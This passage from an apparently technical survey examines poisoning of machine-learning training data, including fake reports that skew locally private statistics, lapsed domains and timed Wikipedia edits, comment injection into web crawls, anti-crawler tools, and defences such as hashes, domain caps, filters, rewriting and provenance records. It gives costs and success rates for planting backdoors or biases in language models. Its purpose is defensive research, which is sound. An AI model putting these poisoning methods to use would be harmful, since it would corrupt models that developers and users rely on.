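| 4 | 98.2% | 1.02 people | 10,200 | 140 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.6 people | 15,800 | 960 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.5 people | 105,000 | 10,000 |

At ε = 0.1, fake browsers that make up 1 percent of the total more than double the estimated number of crashes.

The privacy guarantee doesn't prevent this, because the attacker's browser can skip the random flip. If it started from a false "yes" but then randomised its answer properly, it would add one person to the estimate on average. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes randomised response as robust because each phone can change the sum by at most 1. This is true of the raw count but not of the corrected estimate. In the paper's example, where phones flip 49 percent of answers, one fake "yes" sent without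 the flip would add 25.5 people to the estimate.

### What better protocols can and can't prevent

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) proved in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* that this weakness affects every locally private protocol in which each user independently sends a single message, not just randomised response. An attacker who controls m of n users can increase the error in an estimated proportion by about m/(εn), apart from a constant factor, whereas lying about the input alone would change the estimate by only m/n. The same result applies to averages of gradients, the adjustments that developers use to train a model, so federated learning with noise added on each device has this problem too.

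Manipulation can do more damage when a question has many possible answers. If a developer estimates how often people type each of d words, an attacker can make the total error across all words up to about √d/ε times what lying about inputs could cause. For 10,000 words and ε = 1, that factor is about 100, so an attacker with roughly 1 percent of the users could make the overall word frequencies useless, although the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. A single word is easier to protect, and Cheu and colleagues give a protocol that limits the largest error an attacker can cause on any one word to about m/(εn) times the logarithm of d. They also found that popular protocols are often much easier to manipulate than the best ones, even when both are equally accurate with honest users.

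The proofs show that messages from a manipulated group can look just like honest messages from a different population, so the server can't detect every attack by studying the messages, whatever statistical test it uses.

Cao and colleagues tested how well such checks work against attackers trying to promote chosen items. One test used US census records for 389,894 people, each belonging to one of 102 cities. They set ε to 1, made fake users 5 percent of the total, and had the attacker promote ten cities. The table shows the resulting rise, in percentage points, in those cities' combined estimated share of the population under three reporting methods.

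| What each user sends | No defence | Rescaling | Removing suspected fakes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One city (kRR) | 272 | 43 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| One bit per city (OUE) | 158 | 46 | About 0 | About 0 |
| A hashed city (OLH) | 118 | 43 | 118 | 43 |

Increases can exceed 100 points because the correction can produce impossible estimates. A fake report counts as about 60 people with the one-city method and only 3.2 people with one bit per city, but with one bit per city it can promote all ten cities at once.

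Rescaling shifts and shrinks the estimates so that none is negative and they add up to 100 percent, but the attacker's gain remains large. It also doesn't protect lists of the most popular items, because it preserves the items' order. In another test, fake users making up 5 percent of the total were enough to put ten chosen items among the top 15.

To find fake users, the server looks for groups of items that appear together in too many reports. This caught nearly all the fake users in the one-bit-per-city test. It failed when the attacker promoted only one or two items, when fake users made up 0.1 percent or less, or when they divided the items among themselves. The server can't use this method on reports that contain a single city, because a false report looks like any other. Another method, for attacks that promote a single item, looks for an item whose reports have unusual patterns, but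 it identifies only the item, not the fake users.

To make up 5 percent of the users of a product with 100 million honest ones, an attacker would need more than 5 million fake users. But the gain is proportional to the share, so even 0.1 percent would add about 5.4 percentage points under the one-city method.

Later papers extend the attacks to other statistics. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Frequent Itemset Mining Protocols* (2024) covers sets of items that people tend to have together, *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) covers rankings, and *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (2026) covers triangle counts in networks. *LDPRecover* (2024) is a defense that tries to recover the original frequencies from poisoned data.

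Wang, Luo and Hu (2026), in *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP*, defend a related design in which an intermediary shuffles the reports before the server sees them, so that each needs less noise. Earlier defences for this design covered only frequencies, and theirs applies to a much broader class of queries. Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa have proposed letting the server verify that each device randomised its answer properly, which would remove the extra weight of a fake report. Attestation is meant to achieve the same result by checking the device's software.

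### Limits in Apple's system

A developer can also reduce the weight of a fake report by accepting weaker privacy. A 2022 copy of Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* gives an ε of 4 for emojis and keyboard words. At that level, a fake "yes" in plain randomised response would count as only 1.02 people, but 4 is well above the traditional rule of thumb of 1 or less. Each of Apple's emoji reports also contains 1,024 bits, so an altered device might be able to promote several emojis at once.

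Apple limits each device to one emoji report and two keyboard reports a day. The device itself enforces this quota, and the server discards the network address and any link between reports. It would therefore be hard to detect a device that exceeded the limit or to find its other reports.

### Splitting a report between servers

In Prio, each phone splits its value into random-looking parts and sends each part to a different server, instead of adding noise to its report. Each server adds up the parts it receives, and the servers combine only these totals. Unlike the secure aggregation in the previous section, Prio doesn't require phones to agree on random numbers with one another.

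Suppose three phones have the values 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means that an app crashed. All sums keep only the remainder after division by 101:

| Phone | True value | Part for server A | Part for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 37 | 65 |
| Second | 0 | 80 | 21 |
| Third | 1 | 12 | 90 |
| Total | 2 | 28 | 75 |

The first phone picks 37 at random and chooses 65 so that the parts add up to 102, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101. Server A's parts add up to 129, which leaves 28, and server B's add up to 176, which leaves 75. These two remainders add up to 103, which leaves 2, the correct number of crashes. Neither server can work out any phone's value from its own part.

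A dishonest phone could send 20 to one server and 30 to the other, which would add 50 crashes to the total, and neither server could detect it. Each phone must therefore also send a proof that its value is allowed. For a yes-or-no question, the value x must satisfy x × (x − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do. More complicated rules take more multiplications to check.

The phone does these multiplications itself and encodes them as three polynomials, f and g for the numbers it multiplied and h for the results. It splits this information between the servers too. If the work is correct, h equals f × g everywhere, so the servers check this at a random point the phone can't predict. With M multiplications, a false h can match f × g at no more than 2M points, so cheating almost always fails if the servers choose the point from a vast range of numbers. The servers learn only whether the value passed.

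The proof can also require a phone to choose exactly one option from a list, which prevents the phone from promoting ten cities at once. In the crash example, 10,000 fake browsers could add at most 10,000 crashes, whatever the value of ε. The servers can still add noise for privacy, but only once, to the total. At ε = 0.1, this noise would typically change the total by about 10 to 20 people, compared with 10,000 for randomised response.

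In tests by Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, five servers running Prio were 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy protection, while a comparable system with conventional proofs was 267 times slower. A client needed 26 milliseconds to prepare its report for a survey of 434 true-or-false questions.

### Who runs these systems

ISRG, the non-profit behind the web security service Let's Encrypt, built a Prio service in 2020 to measure how well Covid-19 exposure apps worked. ISRG had processed over 12 billion metrics by the time it renamed the service Divvi Up. According to *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026), Divvi Up has handled over 4.5 billion reports in more than three years of production, with peaks above 450 million a week. Its best-known user is Firefox. Mozilla's *Data Collection* gives the example of counting how many people visit a page with a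 known compatibility problem.

Divvi Up uses the Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP), which was still a draft standard in October 2026. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies the cryptography that DAP uses, including a version of Prio. Prio works best when the developer already has a list of possible answers. Finding new words is harder because the usual approach processes the same reports several times to build up popular words piece by piece, and DAP lets the servers use each report only once.

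### What validity proofs leave open

A proof shows that a value is within the allowed range, not that it is true. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a survey of people's heights that accepts values from 80 to 250 cm. An attacker can't claim to be 400 cm tall but can claim 250. If the true average is 170 cm and 1 percent of reports falsely give 250, the measured average rises by 0.8 cm. A narrower range would reduce the error but exclude some unusually short or tall people.

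An attacker can also send many valid reports or pose as many clients. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest authenticating clients and limiting how many reports each can upload. A report can include an anonymous credential that both servers can check, but DAP doesn't require authentication because some widely used apps have no login. Fake clients are also a privacy risk. If a batch contains 99 reports whose values the attacker knows and one from an honest user, the attacker can subtract the known values from the total to learn the honest user's value.

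The developer also has to rely on separate operators. Prio protects privacy as long as one server is honest, but the total is correct only if all of them are. Either operator can change the result by leaving out reports or returning a false total. If the operators share their data, they can read every report. They should avoid storing their data with the same cloud company, because that company could reassemble the reports. Jones and Geoghegan say the hardest obstacle for most projects was finding an independent organisation willing to run the second server.

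A poisoned total is hard to trace to its source because the developer has no individual values to compare. Monitoring by account doesn't work either if the system removes any record of who uploaded each report. Even if the developer later identifies a fake client, the servers can remove its contribution only if they kept the parts of its report and compute the total again.

A developer can narrow the search by collecting separate totals for each country or app version. A sudden rise in one group would show where to look, though smaller groups give less privacy, as with secure aggregation. It may be easier to check the result before using it. A team can review a few hundred new words by hand before adding them to a keyboard, but reviewing millions of training examples this way would be impractical.

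## Web crawls, where the contributor is a page or a domain

Anyone can publish a web page without an account with the developer, so the developer can't set a quota per account or make extra accounts more expensive. It also can't reliably group pages by author, because information about authors is often missing, as *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) points out.

The domain is the closest substitute for an account, but a poor one, because one party can register hundreds of domains and a single page can contain text from dozens of people who commented on it. There are also too many domains to check by hand. *Organize the Web* (2025) examined 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to build their datasets. This sample had 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million with fewer.

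Honest publishers can also withdraw from crawls. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 28 percent of the most actively maintained, critical sources in C4, a widely used web dataset, became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. An attacker has no reason to opt out, so the poisoned share rises when honest publishers do, as with Cursor's Privacy Mode.

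### Lapsed domains and timed edits

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get examples into a web dataset, and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) measured whether an attacker could do this and how much it would cost.

Attackers can tamper with image datasets such as LAION-400M by buying expired domains. LAION-400M's maintainers publish a list of about 400 million web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants the images has to download them from those addresses. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can register it and choose what later downloaders receive from it. The new owner can't change the captions or add addresses to the list.

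At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M for $60 a year by buying lapsed domains. That is about 41,000 images at 0.15 cents each, whereas a phone verification code for one fake US account costs 26 cents. New datasets are also exposed, because domains can lapse while maintainers are still collecting image addresses. COYO-700M's maintainers spent nearly a year collecting them, and on the day the dataset came out, 0.1 percent of its images were on lapsed domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

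The researchers bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and logged requests to them, without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025 percent) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image in 60 percent of attempts. The researchers searched two datasets for signs that someone had already tried this and found none.

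Their second case was Wikipedia, which asks developers to use its regular snapshots instead of crawling the live site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before they do preserves it permanently. The snapshot process copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could predict roughly when it would reach each one. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5 percent of English articles. Among the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2 percent and the highest was 25.3 percent. They don't expect attacks on that scale, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals' IP addresses.

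### Hashes and delayed snapshots

A list of image addresses can include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does. The downloader hashes each file it receives and discards any whose hash doesn't match the one in the list. This keeps out images that were substituted after the maintainers collected them, but not images that were already poisoned.

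Rejecting every image that doesn't match its original hash discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or compress their pictures. Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have removed 62 percent of the available images. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash.

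Carlini and colleagues report that six of the datasets adopted hashes after the team warned the maintainers. A table in the same paper still lists those six without image hashes, perhaps because it describes them before the warning. The team also added an optional check to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. The check protects only people who turn it on. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had no hashes.

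One proposed defense for Wikipedia is to copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers take an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism, so an attacker who didn't know when an article would be copied would miss the snapshot about 90 percent of the time. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. About 50 percent of reversions happen within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so this would remove roughly four fifths of the vandalism that now gets through. Both measures work less well for articles and languages with few active editors, or if an attacker uses fake accounts to restore the edits.

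Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but it isn't clear that it adopted either fix. In January 2026 it reduced the snapshots from two a month to one and introduced a new kind of export. Staff say the new exports come from a table of current articles that is updated daily, which may make the old predictions less useful. However, the discussion in the foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) mentions neither a random order nor a delay for review. The old process also still produces the main file of articles, which is probably the most useful one for training.

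Neither fix is easy to apply to Common Crawl. It has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors to correct the page, and a legitimate page can change completely between two crawls.

### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker can also add text to pages that belong to others. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a web page would reach a training set. They posted nothing on real websites. Instead, they inserted comments into saved pages from Common Crawl and measured three stages:

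1. Of 181,857 sampled pages, 3.4 percent had a comment section.
2. Text extraction, which removes menus and other clutter, kept 71.9 percent of the inserted comments.
3. The filters for Dolma 3, an open training dataset, kept 5.5 percent of the pages that reached them. General rules about length, repetition and the like passed 28.8 percent, English-language rules passed 40.4 percent of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1 percent of the rest.

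Multiplying the three gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13 percent. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which were enough to plant a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

The 190,000 pages include pages without comments. An attacker who skipped those would need about 6,300 pages if every comment section were open. But in a separate count, only 23 percent of pages with comments allowed posting without an account, and moderators would delete some of the comments before a crawler arrived.

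The comparison with 250 documents also favors the attacker by treating a short comment as equal to a much longer document. Those documents averaged about 1,700 tokens, while the inserted comments averaged 37.5 words. Nobody has shown that 250 comments of this length are enough to plant a backdoor.

The researchers trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to test how such comments would affect them. The poison consisted of short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The researchers measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a favourable answer than to the same answer with the names swapped. A clean model did so a little over half the time. The table shows how many percentage points this rate rose at different poisoned shares, and how much of the rise remained at the highest share after instruction tuning,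 the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | 0.1% poison, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the lowest poisoned share, larger models' preferences shifted more. These models had trained on more text, so the same share contained more poison. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01 percent and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001 percent each trained on between 260,000 and 290,000 poisoned tokens, and their preferences moved by 9.5 and 11.1 points, respectively. Other pairs match less closely, but this pair fits the finding that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data.

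The figure of 250 documents is far too low for these attacks. For the largest model, 0.001 percent of the training text is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. With a 0.13 percent chance of inclusion, an attacker would have to try to comment on nearly 8 million pages.

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. The 65-million-parameter model kept about 40 percent of its shift, and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. Each pair of companies had only 20 test questions, so the small shifts that remain may be partly chance. Poison without labels such as "Q:" and "A:" left no measurable shift in the largest model after tuning. The study tested only a general preference, and tuning might affect a backdoor with a trigger differently.

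In a study by Graf and colleagues, automated advertising networks gave attackers no way to put text into a web crawl. The researchers examined over a million advertising slots from these networks and found no text advertisements in the saved pages, because the slots stay empty until a browser runs the page's code. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, about three quarters of the slots filled with separate frames, whose contents a crawler can't read as part of the page. Another 5.6 percent contained readable text, but advertisers had written none of it. The study didn't cover sponsored articles or advertisements that a publisher places itself.

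The comment estimates come from one set of filters, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. A developer can repeat the calculation for its own pipeline by inserting harmless marked comments into saved pages and counting how many remain after processing.

### Tools that feed crawlers bad data

Some opponents of AI already try to put bad data into training sets. Zhang and colleagues studied three tools that website owners can use against AI crawlers:

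- Poison Fountain is a service that generates new text and code for every request. Website owners can forward crawlers to it.
- Nepenthes produces an endless maze of linked pages filled with text from a simple statistical generator.
- Iocaine builds a similar maze from strings of words, titles and links.

Nepenthes and Iocaine are mainly meant to waste a crawler's time, while Poison Fountain is meant to damage models. Researchers checked 322 Poison Fountain documents by hand and found errors in 68 percent, including invented facts, misused programming functions and broken logic. The text and code otherwise looked normal.

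Crawlers can reach these pages easily. Poison Fountain requires no login and returns generated content even at the address where websites normally post their rules for crawlers. Nepenthes leaves its maze open by default. In a test on a local copy of Iocaine, each request revealed an average of 4.37 new addresses, and 5,053 remained unvisited when the researchers stopped after 1,500 requests. An ordinary site with similar pages ran out of new addresses after 395 requests.

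The team searched Common Crawl for eight public web addresses where such tools serve their output, all of which people had disclosed on Reddit. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl saved output from three of them in 704 captures containing 564 distinct documents. Of these documents, 495 came from the Nepenthes maze, 55 from a maze on a blogger's website, and 14 from Poison Fountain. The other five addresses yielded nothing, in one case because the site blocked AI crawlers and in another because the text appeared only after a browser ran the page's code.

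The researchers searched part of FineWeb, a released training dataset made from Common Crawl, to see whether any output had made it from the crawls into training data. They scanned 443 million documents from two crawls that had captured 36 pages of the Nepenthes maze, and found one of those pages.

These numbers are small, and 14 documents with unrelated errors probably have little effect on a large model, though Zhang and colleagues didn't train models on the output. But the three captured endpoints belong to the tools' own developers. Output that other website owners serve from their domains would be harder to find, especially as Poison Fountain rarely produces the same page twice.

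### Domain lists and caps per domain

A typical pipeline first excludes pages from a list of blocked domains. Blocking the three endpoints would have kept out all 704 captures while removing almost no useful text. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching public announcements for new endpoints, since all three had appeared on Reddit. But if an ordinary website forwards some crawler requests to Poison Fountain, blocking that website also removes its genuine pages. The stricter alternative is to train only on chosen sources.

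A developer could also exclude domains that have changed hands since a dataset's maintainers listed them. Carlini and colleagues looked for changed ownership and altered images when they searched for past attacks. In the 2018 dataset, they found one such domain, which a reseller had bought and filled with advertisements. A stricter comparison of images flagged two more domains, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had briefly let the registration lapse.

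The next control is a cap on how many documents each domain can supply. In the sample from *Organize the Web*, a cap of 1,000 would affect only about 0.13 percent of domains, but an attacker could still place 250 documents using a single domain. With a cap of 10, the attacker would need 25 domains, which would cost $250 at $10 each. A cap of 1 would raise the cost to $2,500, but would also leave only one page from each newspaper and encyclopedia.

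Capping each domain's share of the data also often changes little. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that the most common domain in C4, the New York Times site, supplies less than 0.05 percent of the pages. In mC4-en, google.com supplies over 5 percent of the documents, and in LAION-2B-en, a Shopify domain hosts almost 6 percent of the images. A 1 percent cap would therefore leave C4 unchanged but remove most of the material from the Google and Shopify domains.

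Large domains often belong to hosting companies and contain work by many unrelated people. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) lists Blogspot, WordPress and Tumblr among the top domains in its data. If the developer treats all of Blogspot as one contributor, thousands of honest bloggers share one quota, but if each blog counts separately, an attacker can get another quota by opening another free blog. The developer could set a small cap for each blog and a larger one for the whole host, as with accounts and address ranges in the spam-filter example.

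Caps do little against poisoned comments, because each comment counts towards the domain of the site where it appears. An attacker who leaves one comment on each of thousands of sites stays within any cap.

### Removing comments and copies

The developer can instead remove comment sections before the text enters the pipeline. Graf and colleagues recommend this because current filters evaluate whole pages, so a poisoned comment can get through if the article above it is good. Software that recognises WordPress could handle much of this removal, since 85 percent of the pages with comments used WordPress.

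Removing every comment would reduce the 0.13 percent to zero, but the researchers didn't test how many a real system would miss. It would also delete corrections, personal experience and useful answers from readers, which may make up the entire page on a discussion forum. A developer could lose less of this material by removing comments only where anyone can post without an account, or by waiting before accepting new ones so that moderators have time to delete spam. The developer can find new comments by comparing saved copies of the same page from different crawls.

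Deduplication then removes repeated documents. It reduced the blogger's maze from 179 captures to 55 documents, because the maze served the same pages under many addresses. It removed only 16 of the 525 captures from Nepenthes and Poison Fountain, which generate different text for each page or request. Deduplication also had no effect on the comments in the experiment by Graf and colleagues, because it compared whole documents, and two different articles aren't duplicates just because they contain the same comment. Comparing individual passages might catch repeated comments, though not reworded ones.

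Deleting duplicates can also destroy evidence of how many websites carried an item. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to control more of them. A developer using this check therefore has to count copies before deleting them. The check would, however, exclude rare material, including most original work that appears in only one place.

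### What quality filters catch

Quality filters check for signs of poor text, such as odd punctuation, too many symbols or repeated phrases. Some also use a classifier trained on examples of good pages. Zhang and colleagues ran the tools' output and several kinds of genuine text through reconstructions of the filters behind three open datasets. The table shows the percentage of documents that passed.

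| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Iocaine | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3 | 55.3 | 0.2 |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8 | 79.6 | 1.2 |

The filters removed nearly all of Iocaine's output and most of Nepenthes'. Poison Fountain's text passed more often than ordinary crawled pages under two of the three pipelines, partly because only 28 percent of the ordinary pages were in English. Most of the Poison Fountain text that was removed failed a rule requiring a majority of words to contain a letter. That rule removed a larger share of the genuine technical documentation, which has a similar format.

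The errors in Poison Fountain's code made no visible difference to whether it passed the filters for the training data of StarCoder2, a family of models that write code. Poison Fountain's code passed 93.6 percent of the time, compared with 95.0 percent for unfiltered code from GitHub. In the sample checked by hand, 66.5 percent of the code was defective before filtering and 65.2 percent afterwards. StarCoder2's training data comes from public repositories, not web pages, so Poison Fountain's code would first have to appear in a repository.

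Formatting mattered much more. When the researchers rebuilt the blogger's maze and varied one property at a time, changing only the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs moved its survival rate under FineWeb between 16.4 and 91.9 percent. The classifiers weren't reliable either. Used alone, the DCLM-baseline classifier passed 42.6 percent of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2 percent of genuine English pages from the crawl. Poisoned data from three published attacks also passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the clean versions.

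Graf and colleagues had a language model revise poisoned comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the comments didn't survive filtering significantly more often. This may be because the rest of the page largely determines whether the page passes the filters.

Checking whether a page is correct would address the problem directly, but it is hard to automate. Six language models that assessed Poison Fountain's output agreed with the human reviewers much less than the reviewers agreed with each other. For code, a developer can at least confirm that the functions it calls exist and that the program works as described.

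Stricter filters also discard a lot of good text. DCLM-baseline's pipeline kept only 1.2 percent of pages that FineWeb had already accepted. According to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, filtering removed most of its short documents. Carlini and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier research that filters can erase the experiences of marginalised groups.

### Rewriting pages with a model

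Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. This can destroy a backdoor's trigger even if nobody knows the trigger is there. To test this, Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds of poison into pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Random characters meant to teach a model to produce gibberish survived in 1.2 percent of documents, and repeated instructions survived in 1.0 percent. A third attack paired a trigger phrase with harmful answers. The answers survived in 70 percent of documents but the phrase in only 6.7 percent, so most of the surviving answers no longer appeared with the trigger. Plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 percent of documents.

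An attacker who posted gibberish in comments would therefore have to try over 15 million pages to place 250 documents, up from 190,000. For false claims, the number would rise only to about 290,000. The paraphrasing model had no instruction to check facts, so it treated a false claim like any other sentence.

The study measured only how much poison survived, not how rewriting affected the rest of the text. An encyclopedic style would presumably remove much of the slang, dialect and humour from the data, and the rewriting model could add mistakes. Running the model on every page is also expensive for a dataset of trillions of tokens. The developer could save money by rewriting only pages with open comment sections, but poison on the attacker's own domains would then keep its original wording.

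## Trusted sources and records of where data came from

Neither filtering nor rewriting a web page checks whether it is true. A developer can avoid some of the problem by training only on sources it has reason to trust and recording what each one supplied. But a dataset from a trusted source can still contain poisoned data.

### Three meanings of "trusted"

When developers call a dataset trusted, they may mean that they know who supplied the data, that nobody has altered it since, or that its content is sound. Most security tools support only the first two claims.

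Suppose a vendor sells a spam-filter developer 10,000 labelled emails. The vendor publishes a hash of the file, so the developer can check that its copy is identical. This check fails if an attacker can change both the file and the hash, for instance when both are on the same server. A digital signature is harder to defeat, because anyone can check it but only someone with the vendor's secret key can produce it. But if one of the vendor's employees mislabelled 250 emails before the vendor signed the file, both checks will still pass. A contract doesn't detect the false labels either, though it gives the vendor a reason to be careful and may let the developer claim damages.

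| Measure | Is the source known? | Are the data unaltered? | Is the content sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash, obtained separately from the data | No | Yes | No |
| Digital signature | Yes, unless someone has stolen the key | Yes, since the signing | No |
| Contract or certification | It names who is responsible | No | Only on the supplier's word |
| Review by the developer | No | No | Partly |

In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021), Stokes, England and Kane proposed protecting training data with cryptography instead of using machine learning to look for poisoned data. This should stop an outsider from tampering with data on its way to the developer, but it doesn't help if the attacker is the source of the data.

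Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe the same limit for programs that fetch data from the web. Cryptography can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. They add that a source's reputation is often a good substitute for checking its data. That is reasonable for a weather service, but less so for a website that anyone can edit.

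Software is also poor at judging whether content is sound. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested a system that screens text before an AI agent saves it to memory, the notes the agent consults in later sessions. The system caught 83 percent of texts with hidden instructions but accepted all 360 plainly worded false statements. The wording of these statements doesn't show that they are false, so a screening program would already need to know the right answer to catch them.

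### Official guidance and law

The NSA guidance of May 2025, which agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued together, recommends using data from authoritative sources wherever possible. It also recommends keeping provenance records, which state where each piece of data came from, who handled it and what they did to it. The procedure it describes is roughly as follows:

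1. Check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, then sign it.
2. Store it in a signed database that lets people add entries but not change old ones.
3. When someone edits an item, for instance by cropping an image, save the result as a new entry with a note of the change. The person who made the change signs it.
4. Check the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, stop the training and audit the whole database.

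This makes it difficult to alter data unnoticed after the developer has accepted them. Only the first step concerns whether the data were sound to begin with, and the guidance acknowledges that filtering malicious data out of web-scale datasets is a best-effort task. It advises organisations that can't do the necessary checks to avoid web-crawled datasets until there are better ways to establish trust. Few developers of large language models could follow that advice without giving up most of their data.

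The guidance also suggests content credentials, which attach a signed record of origin and edits to a photo or other file. It notes that the credentials don't show whether the content is true.

Some of its other advice looks doubtful. It suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but in later experiments Souly and colleagues found that this made little difference to backdoors, and Clarke and colleagues found cases where it strengthened them. It also treats abrupt changes in a model's performance as a sign of attack and gradual ones as a sign that the world has changed, but an attacker who knows this can poison the model slowly.

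The NSA guidance is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act makes protection against data poisoning a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. Article 10 requires data governance that covers the origin of the data. Neither article sets an acceptable share or number of poisoned examples. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

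### What it costs to use only chosen sources

Nobody seems to have built a large language model from sources chosen purely for security, but the Common Pile gives some idea of what a developer would give up by doing so. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources whose licences allow anyone to reuse it. The sources include research papers, government documents, old books, computer code and transcripts of over a million YouTube videos.

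The team first trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different dataset. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile beat those trained on three other openly licensed datasets on every benchmark. FineWeb, which comes from ordinary web pages, still gave the best results on most benchmarks. The Common Pile did best on two tests of scientific and academic knowledge, but did clearly worse on tests of everyday common sense. One likely reason is that it contains few personal blogs, hobby sites and sports pages.

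The team then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. On more than half the benchmarks, the first beat comparable models trained on unlicensed text, and it was especially good at code. The second was competitive with models such as Llama 2. Both comparisons used models from 2023 and 2024 with similar training budgets. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most benchmarks.

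At this scale, choosing sources reduces accuracy relatively little, but there isn't enough text for a much larger model. The team had to repeat some sources about six times for the first Comma model and up to 16 times for the second. Repetition could also make poisoning easier. If a repeated document counts as a new poisoned example each time, an attacker could reach 250 examples with 42 documents in a source the model sees six times. Souly and colleagues didn't test this, and repeated copies may teach a model less than new documents.

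The Common Pile is also easier for outsiders to poison than a corpus chosen for security would be. An open licence doesn't limit who can contribute, and the sources include wikis, question-and-answer sites and public comments on GitHub. A corpus limited to sources that outsiders can't easily edit would be smaller. KL3M, one of the three openly licensed datasets in the comparison, comes close to such a corpus because it consists almost entirely of government documents. It has three terabytes of text and did worse than the Common Pile on every benchmark. Stricter selection would probably reduce a general-purpose model's performance more than this comparison suggests, because KL3M's builders didn't have to exclude documents for security reasons.

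Still, some licence checks would also help with security. People often republish copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to give. Kandpal and colleagues call this licence laundering, and they left out sources when they weren't confident that the licence came from the copyright holder. For web pages, they looked for licence notices in 52 Common Crawl snapshots, checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand, and kept only those where everything had an open licence. They also chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. A developer doing such checks could also ask who is able to publish on each site.

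### A small trusted set as an anchor

A developer who needs untrusted data may be able to learn from it safely by using a small trusted set. FLTrust does this for federated learning. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) proved in *Learning from Untrusted Data* that a few trusted examples can sometimes be enough even when most of the training data is malicious.

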